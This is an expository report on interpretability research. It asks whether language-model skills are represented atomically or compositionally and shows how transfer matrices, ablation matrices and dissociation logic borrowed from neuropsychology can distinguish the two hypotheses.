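# Compositional and Atomic Representations of Skills in Neural Networks, and How Transfer and Ablation Test for Them

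## What it means for a skill to be atomic or compositional

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the program's outputs fit a body of examples. Large language models are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. They can translate, add and recall when a novelist was born, but no programmer wrote the steps they use. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps from the network's internals.

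A skill here means the ability to map a defined class of inputs to correct outputs, as measured by performance on a task. A network's representation of a skill is atomic if one internal unit holds the skill and serves no other purpose, and compositional if the network assembles the skill from intermediate results that other skills also use. For example, one skill is giving the birth year of a book's author. For *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, the answer is 1971, the year John Boyne was born. A network could get this answer by looking up the author and then the author's birth year, using the same two lookups it uses for ordinary questions about authors and birthdays. It could also get the same answer by storing a year for each title, without ever representing Boyne.

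### The parts of a network

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each token. Each of these numbers is an activation: a value that changes with the input, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends. The list passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions:

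h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, h″ is the stream as it leaves, and Attn(h) is the summed output of the layer's attention heads. An attention head moves information between tokens. At each position, it computes weights over the positions in the text and adds a weighted mixture of the information they hold. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block treats each position separately. It multiplies the activations by a matrix to get a much longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number on that list, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. Each entry on the longer list is a neuron. Because layers only add to the residual stream, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting values plus the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP blocks. A researcher can therefore examine what one component contributed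 and remove it.

The residual stream has d numbers per token, which together define a point in d-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the d numbers, and projecting the activations onto it measures how strongly the pattern is present. Directions became a common unit of study because single neurons proved hard to interpret. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, so each neuron takes part in many features. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons can also arise without it.

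A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "the author is John Boyne". Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the activations, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current meanings: a neuron, a linear direction, an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned patterns), and a node in a circuit (a small set of components that is causally responsible for a behaviour). The number of parts a skill has depends on what one counts as a part. An intermediate feature is one that the network computes on the way to an answer and uses in later steps.

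Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. In ablation, a researcher disables part of a network by replacing its activations with zero, an average, or values from another input, then measures which skills get worse. In transfer, the researcher trains the network on one skill and measures how performance on another skill changes.

### The two hypotheses

Write P(s) for the set of parts that do causal work when the network exercises skill s.

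- The skill s is atomic if P(s) contains exactly one unit and that unit belongs to P(t) for no other skill t.
- The skill s is compositional if P(s) has at least two members and at least one of them belongs to P(t) for some other skill t.

In the network that uses lookups, the sets for three skills might be these:

- P(author of a book) = {title → author}
- P(birth year of a person) = {person → year}
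- P(birth year of a book's author) = {title → author, person → year}

The last skill is compositional. In the network that stores a year for every title, P(birth year of a book's author) = {title → year}. The skill is atomic in that network as long as nothing else uses the stored title-to-year mapping.

Every skill in a language model uses the initial token values and the final step that turns activations into words. If those count as parts, all skills share parts and the atomic hypothesis is false by definition. P(s) therefore has to exclude such general machinery, and what counts as general is a matter of judgement. In practice, "no other skill" also means no other skill that anyone tested. A unit that only one of six tested tasks appears to use may also be used by a seventh, so a claim that a skill is atomic stays provisional, and one well-established case of sharing is enough to refute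 it.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) proposed a related idea, structural compositionality, in *Break It Down*. In one of their tasks, a network must pick the odd one out of four images, three of which contain two shapes, one inside the other and touching it. A structurally compositional network has a subnetwork that detects "inside" and a separate one that detects "touching", and disabling either leaves the other largely intact. If the network instead stores a template for the combination, damage to it should hurt both judgements equally. Their definition concerns whether the parts of a single skill can be separated, while the definition by P(s) also requires that some of those parts work for other skills.

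### Task, behaviour and mechanism

The word "compositional" attaches to tasks, to behaviour and to internal mechanisms, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

A task is formally compositional if it can be written as g(f(x)). The book question has this form, where x is a title, f is "author of" and g is "birth year of". The form is a property of the task's description and implies nothing about any network. The same task can often be described in several ways. For example, adding ten to a number and then doubling the result gives the same answer as doubling the number and then adding twenty, and the formula doesn't determine which procedure a network will learn.

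Behaviour is compositional if a system that handles the parts correctly also tends to handle the whole. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that people who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John", and concluded that human mental representations must have parts that recombine. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, point out that machine-learning benchmarks usually test only behaviour, while Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations. Compositional behaviour implies compositional representations only if the task has no simpler solution, which is very hard to guarantee. For example, SCAN, a well-known benchmark that appears to test recombination, asks a network to turn commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into sequences of actions. Other researchers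 have argued that simple modelling tricks can earn a good score on it without any structured representation.

Failure also proves little about whether a network's representation is compositional, because the network may represent the right parts and then lose them in a later stage of processing. Lepori and colleagues describe a system that represents colour and shape separately but has learned that blue things are rare. It may label a blue circle red even though its representation is compositional.

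Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, call a mechanism compositional if the network computes f(x) on the way to g(f(x)), and direct if the answer appears with no detectable trace of f(x). They found both kinds in the same model on tasks of the same form. Failing to detect f(x), such as the author's name, does not show that it is absent. Even a clear trace of f(x) is not enough to establish a compositional representation as defined by P(s), because the network might compute "John Boyne" with machinery that it uses only for this type of question.

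### Cases between the poles

A skill with several parts and no sharing is the simplest case that fits neither definition. The extreme example is a network trained from scratch on a single task, which may have cleanly separable parts but has no second skill to share them with. A skill with only one part also fits neither definition if other skills use that part. In the lookup network above, "author of a book" has a single member in its set, and the book-and-birth-year skill uses it too. Simple skills that are used in other skills will often be of this kind, so a network with many compositional skills need not contain any atomic ones.

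A network may also copy a part. A transformer runs from its bottom layer to its top layer once for each token it produces, so a lookup stored in an upper layer is out of reach for a step that has to happen earlier. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, worked out what this costs for questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?". With |N| people and |R| relations between them:

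- One table of all the single facts takes about |N||R| log|N| bits, and a network that could consult the table twice would need nothing more.
- A network that keeps one copy of the table for the first step and another for the second needs about twice as much.
- A network that memorises every two-step answer separately needs |N||R|² log|N| bits, which is |R| times the single table, or 17 times with the 17 relations in their data.

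The amount of information stored in their small transformers best fit the two-copy scheme, although a direct search of the activations did not find the intermediate answers. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a related failure to the upper layers' inability to reuse the lower layers' lookup. They fixed this failure by making the two halves of the network share parameters.

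When a network computes the same function in two places, once for each of two skills, whether the skills share a part depends on how "part" is defined. They have no part in common if a part is a unit at a particular location, and both can then look self-contained, but they do share one if a part is a function, regardless of location. Ablation acts on particular locations, so it can test only the definition based on location.

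A model can also use a direct route and a stepwise one together. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features for Texas on the way to "Austin", and also a shortcut that skipped that step. P(s) then contains the parts of both routes, so the skill is neither purely direct nor purely stepwise. The mixture can differ between questions within the same skill.

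Whether a skill looks like a single unit can depend on how closely it is examined. In the same model, Lindsey and colleagues found that 36 + 59 is split into parallel paths. One path estimates that the sum is near 92, another computes the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and the two results together give 95. Tasks that nobody would label "addition" use some of the same parts. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also becomes active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, for instance when the model has to predict the year 1995 for volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. The units themselves can be divided further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) decomposes a dictionary entry for "Einstein" into entries such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

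Analyzing a network in coarse units can also make unrelated skills appear to share a component. Because of superposition, two skills may rely on the same neuron but use unrelated features. Anyone who calls a skill atomic or compositional therefore needs to specify whether the units are heads, neurons, directions or dictionary entries.

### "Atomic skill" as other papers use it

Much of the literature uses "atomic skill" for a simple skill that is an ingredient of a harder one. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to two abilities, recalling facts from the network's parameters and reading facts from the supplied text, and studies how a model learns to combine them. Its questions for each atomic skill already chain two to five facts, so "atomic" can hardly mean that the skill has no parts. Yuan and colleagues (2025), reviewed in *Primitives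 and Paths* (2026), also distinguish having atomic skills, meaning single functions such as f and g, from being able to compose them. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses "atomic" to describe inputs instead. In its puzzles, some "control" bits select which other bits matter, and the answer is whether the selected bits contain an odd or even number of ones. A sample is atomic if exactly one control bit is on.

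*SkillPyramid* (2026), a framework for software agents that build up a library of skills, uses "atomic" in nearly the opposite sense from this report. Its atomic skills are minimal capabilities that appear across multiple skills, whereas an atomic representation, as defined here, is one that other skills do not use. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) uses "skill" to mean a direction in a model's activations, which most interpretability researchers would call a feature. These directions combine to describe a behaviour as basis vectors combine to describe a point. "Basic skill" is a safer name for a skill that serves as an ingredient in others, since it leaves open how the network represents it.

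### Why it matters which is true

Suppose a model has the wrong birth year for John Boyne and a developer wants to correct it. If the model uses the same person-to-year lookup to answer when Boyne was born and when the author of his book was born, one edit can fix both answers. If it stores a year for each title, or uses a second copy of the lookup for the book question, the edit fixes only the answer to the question that names Boyne.

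Compositional skills are harder to remove than atomic ones. A developer could remove an atomic skill by deleting its one unit, leaving every other skill intact. Deleting the parts that a compositional skill shares with other skills would damage those skills too. If the developer keeps the shared parts, most of what the skill needs stays in the network, and a little further training might restore it.

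Michaud and colleagues also found that skills with no ingredients in common can be hard to separate by removing neurons. They trained small networks on two composite puzzles that used entirely different input bits, then tried to remove one puzzle by cutting as many neurons as they could while keeping the other. Brief retraining often recovered some of the unwanted puzzle too, although the two separated cleanly in some training runs. The networks had spread both puzzles across overlapping sets of neurons. So a developer who wants to remove a skill needs to know which features it uses and whether the removal method can target those features individually.

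## What each hypothesis predicts for transfer and ablation

Researchers cannot read P(s) directly off a trained network, so each hypothesis needs translating into predictions about transfer and ablation. Five skills are enough to do that. If the network is compositional, let their parts be:

- Digit addition, such as "17 + 25": {read digits, add}
- Word addition, such as "seventeen plus twenty-five": {read number words, add}
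- Digit comparison, such as "Which is larger, 17 or 25?": {read digits, compare}
- A mixed task, such as "Which is larger, 17 + 25 or 40?": {read digits, add, compare}
- Spelling: {recall spelling}

If the network is atomic, each of the five skills has its own single unit. Spelling is atomic under both hypotheses. It serves as a control because any improvement in spelling from arithmetic training must come through the general machinery that P(s) leaves out.

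### The transfer matrix

A transfer matrix has a row for each skill i that the network trains on and a column for each skill j that the researcher tests. There are two common ways to fill in cell (i, j). One is the raw gain:

G(i, j) = acc_j(after training on i) − acc_j(before training on i)

Here acc_j is accuracy on skill j, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1. The other is the training saved:

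S(i, j) = 1 − N(j | i) / N(j)

N(j) is the number of examples a fresh network needs to reach a set standard on skill j, and N(j | i) is the number a network needs if it has already learned skill i.

Assume for now that every part takes 1,000 examples to learn, that the network forgets nothing, and that joining parts together costs nothing. A fresh network then needs 3,000 examples to learn the mixed task. A network that has learned digit addition can already read digits and add, so it needs only the 1,000 examples that teach comparison, and it saves 2/3 of the training. In the other direction, a network that has learned the mixed task already has both parts of digit addition. It needs no further examples, and the saving is 1. The general rule is that transfer equals the share of the target's parts that the network has already learned:

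S(i, j) = |P(i) ∩ P(j)| / |P(j)|

For the compositional network, this rule gives the following table of training saved.

| Trained on (row), tested on (column) | Digit addition | Word addition | Digit comparison | Mixed task | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit addition | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Word addition | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Digit comparison | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Mixed task | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
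| Spelling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the atomic network, the table has 1 down the diagonal and 0 in every other cell.

Raw gain distinguishes the two hypotheses much less well. A network that can read digits and add, but cannot compare, still has to guess at the mixed task, so its raw gain is 0 although it has done two thirds of the learning. If a skill needs all its parts, raw gain appears only when the earlier training covered every part. The compositional table of raw gains therefore has only two 1s off the diagonal, from the mixed task to digit addition and from the mixed task to digit comparison. A researcher who tested only digit addition, word addition and digit comparison would see no raw gain between them under either hypothesis.

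Real parts won't all take the same number of examples to learn. If adding takes 8,000 examples and every other part takes 1,000, learning digit addition first saves 9/10 of the training for the mixed task, while learning digit comparison first saves only 2/10. The zeros and ones in the table are safer to interpret than the fractions because they don't depend on how many examples each part takes. S(i, j) is 0 whenever the skills share nothing and 1 whenever the target has no part left to learn.

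If all parts take the same amount of training, the ratio of S(i, j) to S(j, i) is |P(i)| / |P(j)|, so transfer between two overlapping skills is unequal whenever one has more parts. For example, word addition saves 1/3 of the mixed task and the mixed task saves 1/2 of word addition, although neither skill contains the other. Full transfer in one direction and partial transfer in the other indicates that one skill's parts are nested inside the other's. The mixed task transfers fully to digit addition because {read digits, add} lies inside {read digits, add, compare}, but digit addition transfers only partly to the mixed task because it lacks comparison. The atomic hypothesis predicts no asymmetry, since every off-diagonal cell is 0.

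The rule also leaves out how well a task teaches its parts. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses a demanding version of training saved. It draws an arrow from skill i to skill j if a network learns j from an even mixture of the two with no more total data than from examples of j alone. Half the mixture is examples of i, so an arrow means that those examples were at least as useful for learning j as j's own. Counting parts would predict a tie at best, and only when i contains every part of j. But in three-digit addition, a network learned to give the ones digit in 32% fewer steps when it also trained on the tens digit, which it doesn't need to get the ones digit right. The two skills may well share a part that adds single digits, but the size of the saving shows that transfer can exceed what shared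 parts alone would predict. The result also shows that one skill can speed up learning another without being a prerequisite for it.

### Identical elements

The rule of shared parts is older than neural networks. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published experiments on whether practice at one mental task improves others. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. Before and after this practice, they judged other areas without correction. All but one person improved more on areas shaped like the practice rectangles than on areas of other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads only where two tasks have identical elements, and that words such as "attention" and "observation" name large collections of particular abilities.

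Their elements were concrete. One was knowing what 49 square centimetres looks like as a rectangle, which lets a person judge that a triangle is about the same size. Another was having discovered a tendency to guess too low, which a person can correct for with any shape. These are parts in the sense of P(s), and the experiment is one row of a transfer matrix.

Thorndike and Woodworth also distinguished raw gain from training saved. They tested how well people performed, but noted that practice on one task might make another quicker to learn while leaving performance on it unchanged. They allowed that improving one function may injure another. The share rule cannot produce a negative number, so a negative cell in a real transfer matrix points to interference, such as training that overwrites a part another skill relies on.

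Identical elements explain transfer only if the researcher specifies them in advance. If the researcher infers a shared part from the transfer and then uses that part to explain the transfer, no result could contradict the explanation. The parts are given in the five-skill example, but researchers have to guess them in a language model, which is one reason to use ablation as well.

### The ablation matrix

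Let C(i) be the set of components that a researcher has found for skill i. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measure the damage that one task's components do to another task as a drop in accuracy. In the notation used here:

A(i, j) = acc_j(nothing ablated) − acc_j(C(i) ablated)

Suppose the search has found exactly the right parts, so that C(i) = P(i), and that a skill fails completely when it loses any part. Then A(i, j) is 1 if skills i and j share at least one part and 0 otherwise. The compositional network gives this table.

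| Ablated circuit (row), tested on (column) | Digit addition | Word addition | Digit comparison | Mixed task | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit addition | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Word addition | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Digit comparison | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed task | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Spelling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The atomic network again gives 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

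Unlike the transfer table, this one is symmetric. Ablating the whole circuit for digit addition removes reading and adding, so the mixed task fails. Ablating the whole circuit for the mixed task removes reading, adding and comparing, so digit addition fails. The two results don't show that one skill contains the other. The usual measure of overlap between circuits doesn't show this either. Li and Subramani use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components in both circuits by the number in either. It is 2/3 for digit addition and the mixed task, in either order.

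The ablation table is symmetric because it assumes that a skill fails completely when it loses any one part. If accuracy instead fell in proportion to the parts lost, the ablation table would be identical to the table of training saved, including its asymmetries. Complete failure is the more natural assumption for tasks that run in steps, because a network can't compare a sum that it never computed.

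Ablating shared and exclusive parts separately recovers the asymmetry between tasks. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani ablate three sets of components, each on its own: the shared core, which is in both circuits, the components found only for the first task, and those found only for the second. For digit addition and the mixed task, the shared core is {read digits, add}, and removing it ruins both. Removing {compare}, which only the mixed task uses, ruins only the mixed task. No ablation ruins only digit addition, because the mixed task also uses every part of digit addition. For digit addition and word addition, removing {add} ruins both, removing {read digits} ruins only digit addition, and removing {read number words} ruins only word addition. In an atomic network, the shared core is empty for every pair of tasks.

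Li and Subramani summarise a whole column of the ablation matrix in one number, the specificity gap. With n tasks it is:

gap(j) = A(j, j) − [sum of A(i, j) over all i ≠ j] / (n − 1)

In the atomic network every gap is 1. In the compositional network the gap is 1 for spelling, 1/2 for word addition and digit comparison, and 1/4 for digit addition and the mixed task. These gaps depend heavily on which tasks are in the set. Without spelling, the gaps for digit addition and the mixed task fall to 0, even though the researcher has identified every part correctly and no two skills have the same parts. A small gap can also mean that any ablation of that size would have done the same damage, which is why researchers compare circuits with random sets of components of the same size.

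### Single and double dissociation

The reasoning behind ablation comes from the study of people with brain injuries. In 1955, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber warned that a single dissociation, in which an injury impairs one ability and spares another, does not show that the two abilities use different parts of the brain (Davies, 2010, *Double Dissociation*). For example, damage to the temporal lobes impaired people's ability to tell things apart by sight. Even if they could still do so by touch, sight might be more vulnerable to the same damage.

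An example shows how difficulty alone can do this. Suppose a network adds numbers one column at a time and uses the same part for every column. It gets each column right 99.9% of the time, errors in different columns are independent, and carrying can be ignored. An ablation then damages that part, so the network gets each column right only 95% of the time.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
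|---|---|---|---|
| One-column sum | 99.9% | 95.0% | 4.9 points |
| Ten-column sum | 99.0% | 59.9% | 39.1 points |

Both tasks use the same part, but the loss is eight times as large on the long sum, so a researcher who saw only the last column of the table might conclude that long addition has its own circuit. Karl Lashley, whose work Teuber drew on, had found something similar in rats. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was, seriously disturbed their ability to run a complex maze, but they kept the habit of running a simpler maze after losing as much as half.

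Teuber's remedy was to look for the opposite case as well. In a double dissociation, one patient is impaired on task II but not on task I, and another patient, with an injury elsewhere, has the reverse pattern. If task II were merely more fragile, we would not expect to find the second patient.

In 1960s memory research, a second patient provided evidence against a model that the first had fitted. The dominant model held that memories reach long-term storage through short-term memory, which makes the parts of short-term memory a subset of the parts of long-term memory. The first patient, HM, could not form new long-term memories after surgery on both temporal lobes but could still repeat six digits. This is like losing {compare} in the five-skill example, where the larger skill fails and the one nested inside it survives. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described KF, who could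 recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. If the parts were nested, damage to KF's short-term memory would also have impaired long-term learning, so psychologists had to consider a route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store.

Shallice later showed that even a double dissociation can come from a single resource, if researchers compare the wrong numbers. Suppose two tasks depend on the same resource. Task I tolerates moderate damage and then collapses, while task II declines steadily.

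| Capacity left in the component | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% (patient A) | 95% | 70% |
| 30% (patient B) | 10% | 30% |

Patient A can do better on task I than on task II, and patient B better on task II than on task I, even when the only difference between them is that B has more damage to the same component. Shallice avoided this problem by comparing the two patients on each task. He required patient A to do better than patient B on one task and worse on the other, whereas here A does better on both. If more damage never improves performance, different amounts of damage to one resource cannot produce the crossover he required.

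In an ablation matrix, this means comparing cells within a column, where the task stays the same and the ablated circuit changes. The specificity gap makes this comparison, so differences in task difficulty affect it less than they affect a comparison along a row. A pair of tasks passes Shallice's test if, for each task, ablating its own circuit reduces performance more than ablating the other task's circuit does.

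Compositional skills can also pass this test. Digit addition and word addition share the part that adds, but ablating {read digits} impairs only digit addition, and ablating {read number words} impairs only word addition. *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) describes two tasks that share almost all their machinery but each have one tiny component of their own. Damage to these tiny components can produce an arbitrarily extreme dissociation. For example, one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, although people digest both foods with the same system. To decide between the atomic and compositional hypotheses, a researcher has to look for a part whose loss impairs both kinds of addition but not spelling.

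### Plaut's network

Psychologists found a further weakness in the inference from double dissociation to separate parts once they could damage artificial networks. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) describes a network that took the letters of a word and settled on a pattern of semantic features representing its meaning. One set of connections led from the letters towards the meaning. Another linked the meaning units to "clean-up" units, which pulled a rough pattern towards the nearest learned meaning. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract words.

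Patients show a double dissociation between abstract and concrete words. The patient CAV read 55% of abstract words correctly and 36% of concrete ones, whereas PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. Plaut's network reproduced both patterns, although it had no separate store for either kind of word. Removing connections from the letters mostly harmed abstract words, and removing connections to the clean-up units mostly harmed concrete words. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but concrete words, with their richer patterns, got more help from clean-up, while abstract words depended more on the direct connections from the letters.

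The two skills have the same parts in P(s) and differ only in how much they rely on each one. P(s), as defined so far, records only whether a skill uses a part, so it predicts that ablating either part will damage both skills. A double dissociation shows that two skills use the network differently, but the difference may be one of degree.

Bullinaria (2005) replies in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that Plaut's result is sound and that the dispute is over the definition of "module". Two places in the network contributed differently to the two kinds of word, and damage to each had the effect one would expect. Bullinaria suggests that everyone would be less confused without the term. This reply seems right, but it gives up most of what psychologists had wanted from double dissociation. They had hoped to find a part for each task, and Plaut's two places did not correspond to separate tasks.

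A second reply is that some early demonstrations worked only because the networks were tiny, as Bullinaria and Nick Chater found. With few units, a single unit can matter so much to a particular item that it behaves like a module, and random damage then produces dissociations in any direction. In their simulations, the apparent double dissociations became single ones as the networks grew. Bullinaria estimates that avoiding the problem can take tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units. But small size doesn't explain every counterexample. Bullinaria later trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, presenting the irregular items about 30 times as often. Regularity and frequency both protect an item from damage, but at different rates. With this balance between them, two types of damage produced a crossover double dissociation, although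 the network had no separate parts for the two kinds of item.

Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, repeated Plaut's experiment with a simpler network that had no hidden layer and so less room for modules. They trained ten networks, copied each one ten times and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections between letters and meaning usually harmed abstract words more, but in some of the 100 copies it harmed concrete words more. Damage to the connections among the meaning units disproportionately harmed only concrete words. Malharin and colleagues count the mixed results from the letter-to-meaning connections as a double dissociation, because neuropsychologists have accepted one patient of each kind as enough.

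That result is weaker than Plaut's, because among 100 random injuries, some are likely to fall on each side of the line by chance. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found the same thing in a network with a single route, and argued that its apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. In an artificial network, a researcher can easily deal with this kind of chance by repeating an ablation many times and comparing averages instead of picking out the extreme cases. Averaging doesn't address Plaut's objection, because the difference between the two sites was systematic.

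In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) showed that one process can produce both single and double dissociations. They proposed looking for a reversed association, which supports a firmer conclusion. In this pattern, performance on two tasks changes in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. Digit addition and word addition would show it, because both get worse when the network loses {add}, while switching from ablating {read digits} to ablating {read number words} improves digit addition and worsens word addition. Kadlec and van Rooij describe a reversed association as sufficient to infer at least two underlying processes, but each process need not belong to only one task. In Plaut's network, for example, both tasks use both sets of connections.

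Davies draws the more moderate lesson from these cases that a double dissociation can make one explanation better than another, though it doesn't establish separate modules with certainty. Neuropsychologists, like other scientists, have never had a rule that leads with certainty from data to theory, so they choose the best explanation available. A researcher interpreting an ablation matrix should likewise ask which other part structures would have produced it and how plausible they are.

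### Different parts, same tables

Several part structures would often have produced the same matrix. In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Glymour (1994) raised this problem for the study of patients, arguing that patterns of impairment may not be enough to discover how the normal mind is organised. The same problem arises for networks, even if every measurement is perfect.

The atomic hypothesis's clearest prediction is a table with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Skills with several unshared parts give the same table, as do skills that each use their own copy of a function, such as {read digits, add₁} and {read number words, add₂}. The table therefore supports the claim that the skills are separate, but does not show whether each is a single unit.

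Transfer and ablation can distinguish two parts from a single combined part only if some tested skill uses one without the other. Suppose a researcher tests only digit addition, the mixed task and spelling. Every skill here that reads digits also adds, and vice versa. A single part that does both and takes 2,000 examples to learn would therefore give the same transfer and ablation tables as two parts that take 1,000 each. The researcher could tell these cases apart by also testing word addition, which requires adding but not reading digits, or digit comparison, which requires reading digits but not adding.

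More skills do not always help. Take three skills and two possible ways of building them:

- With a common part: {h, x}, {h, y}, {h, z}
- With a different part shared by each pair: {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c}

In both structures, every skill has two parts and shares one with each of the other skills. Every off-diagonal cell is therefore 1/2 in the transfer matrix and 1 in the ablation matrix, and every Jaccard index is 1/3. But only the first structure has a part that all three skills use.

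Psychologists argued over this same ambiguity a century ago. Charles Spearman took the pattern of correlations between people's scores on different mental tests as evidence of a single general ability. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, used dice to show that the pattern was equally consistent with no such ability. To see how this works with the three skills, suppose each part is a die and each skill is a test score equal to the sum of its two dice. Any two scores then correlate at 1/2, whether all three share one die or each pair shares a different one. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, report that a modern version of Thomson's model can account for the existing data as well as Spearman's does.

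Someone studying a network can run two experiments that Spearman and Thomson could not. The first is to train on the first two skills together and then test the third. If all three skills share a common part, the network has already learned h but not z, so it needs only half the usual training on the third skill. If each pair of skills shares a part, the network has already learned b and c and needs no more training. The second is to ablate the parts one at a time. Ablating h disables all three skills, while ablating a, b or c disables only two. The standard matrices include neither experiment, because they come from training on one skill at a time and ablating one whole circuit at a time.

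## Small networks trained on tasks whose parts are known

The predictions for the five skills were easy to derive because the parts were given. Researchers can approximate this by building a task from parts they choose and training a small network on it from scratch. They then know what a compositional solution would contain, control which parts the network is trained on, and can repeat the training dozens of times because the network is small. They still have to check whether the network uses the parts they chose.

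### Parities built from smaller parities

Michaud and colleagues invented the control-bit puzzles described earlier, whose full name is compositional multitask sparse parity. Each control bit selects a fixed group of the remaining bits, which are called task bits. The groups don't overlap, and the network has to learn which positions belong to which group. The answer is the parity of the selected bits, which is 1 if they contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise.

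A small version has three control bits and nine task bits. Suppose group A is positions 1, 4 and 8, group B is positions 2, 5 and 9, and group C is positions 3, 6 and 7. With the task bits 101011000, the answers are:

| Control bits | Groups selected | Selected task bits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 010 | B | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 001 | C | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 110 | A and B | 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
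| 111 | A, B and C | 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0 and 1, 1, 0 | 0 |

A network can solve the fourth row by counting ones across all six bits. It can also compute the parity of A and the parity of B, as it does in the first two rows, and then take the parity of the two results. The second method is compositional, with the parities of A and B as intermediate features.

The main experiment used 64 task bits and four groups of four bits, so the whole puzzle depended on 16 bits. When Michaud and colleagues trained networks on an equal mixture of the four parts and the whole, 27 of 40 learned the whole within 2 billion samples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. When they trained on the whole alone, none of the 40 networks learned it within 2 billion samples, even though every sample was an example of the whole, compared with one in five in the mixture.

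The size of the search explains much of this. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 positions from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Training doesn't try these sets one by one, but it gets very little information from partly correct guesses, because a guess with even one wrong position predicts the answer no better than chance. A network that already computes the four small parities only has to combine four values.

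The effect is larger than the share rule for transfer would have predicted, because the rule assumes that a fresh network can learn the parts by training on the whole task. With parities, networks trained on the whole task learned nothing useful about the parts in the time allowed.

If networks combine small parities into a large one, a second hidden layer should help, since the first can compute the small parities and the second can combine them. Michaud and colleagues compared three shapes of network on the mixture of parts and whole:

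| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Parameters | Networks that learned the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 25,602 | 27 of 40 |
| 1 | 128 | 9,090 | 19 of 40 |
| 1 | 361 | 25,633 | 16 of 40 |

The gap between 27 and 19 could be chance, but the deeper networks also learned much faster than shallow ones, even those with the same number of parameters. So depth helps, as the compositional account predicts.

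But nearly half of the shallow networks also learned the whole task, even though they have no later layer to combine the results of an earlier one. Michaud and colleagues point out that some of the benefit of training on the parts must therefore come from something other than combining results across layers. Training on the parts may, for example, help the network find which 16 of the 64 bits matter. The experiment is strong evidence that training on the parts can be necessary for learning the whole, but weaker evidence that the trained network computes the whole from those parts. Michaud and colleagues also call the task "fairly contrived" and note that developers can train many specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, without a broad range of other tasks.

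### Unrelated puzzles in the same neurons

The same puzzle allows a test of ablation. In the pruning experiment mentioned earlier, each of the two composite puzzles used three groups of three bits. Michaud and colleagues scored each neuron by how much the error on the first puzzle changed when they removed it:

score = |error with the neuron removed − error with the network intact|

They then removed neurons, starting with the lowest-scoring, and retrained the rest for 1,000 steps on the first puzzle. A fresh network could not learn the puzzle in so few steps, so any ability that came back had probably survived the pruning in some form.

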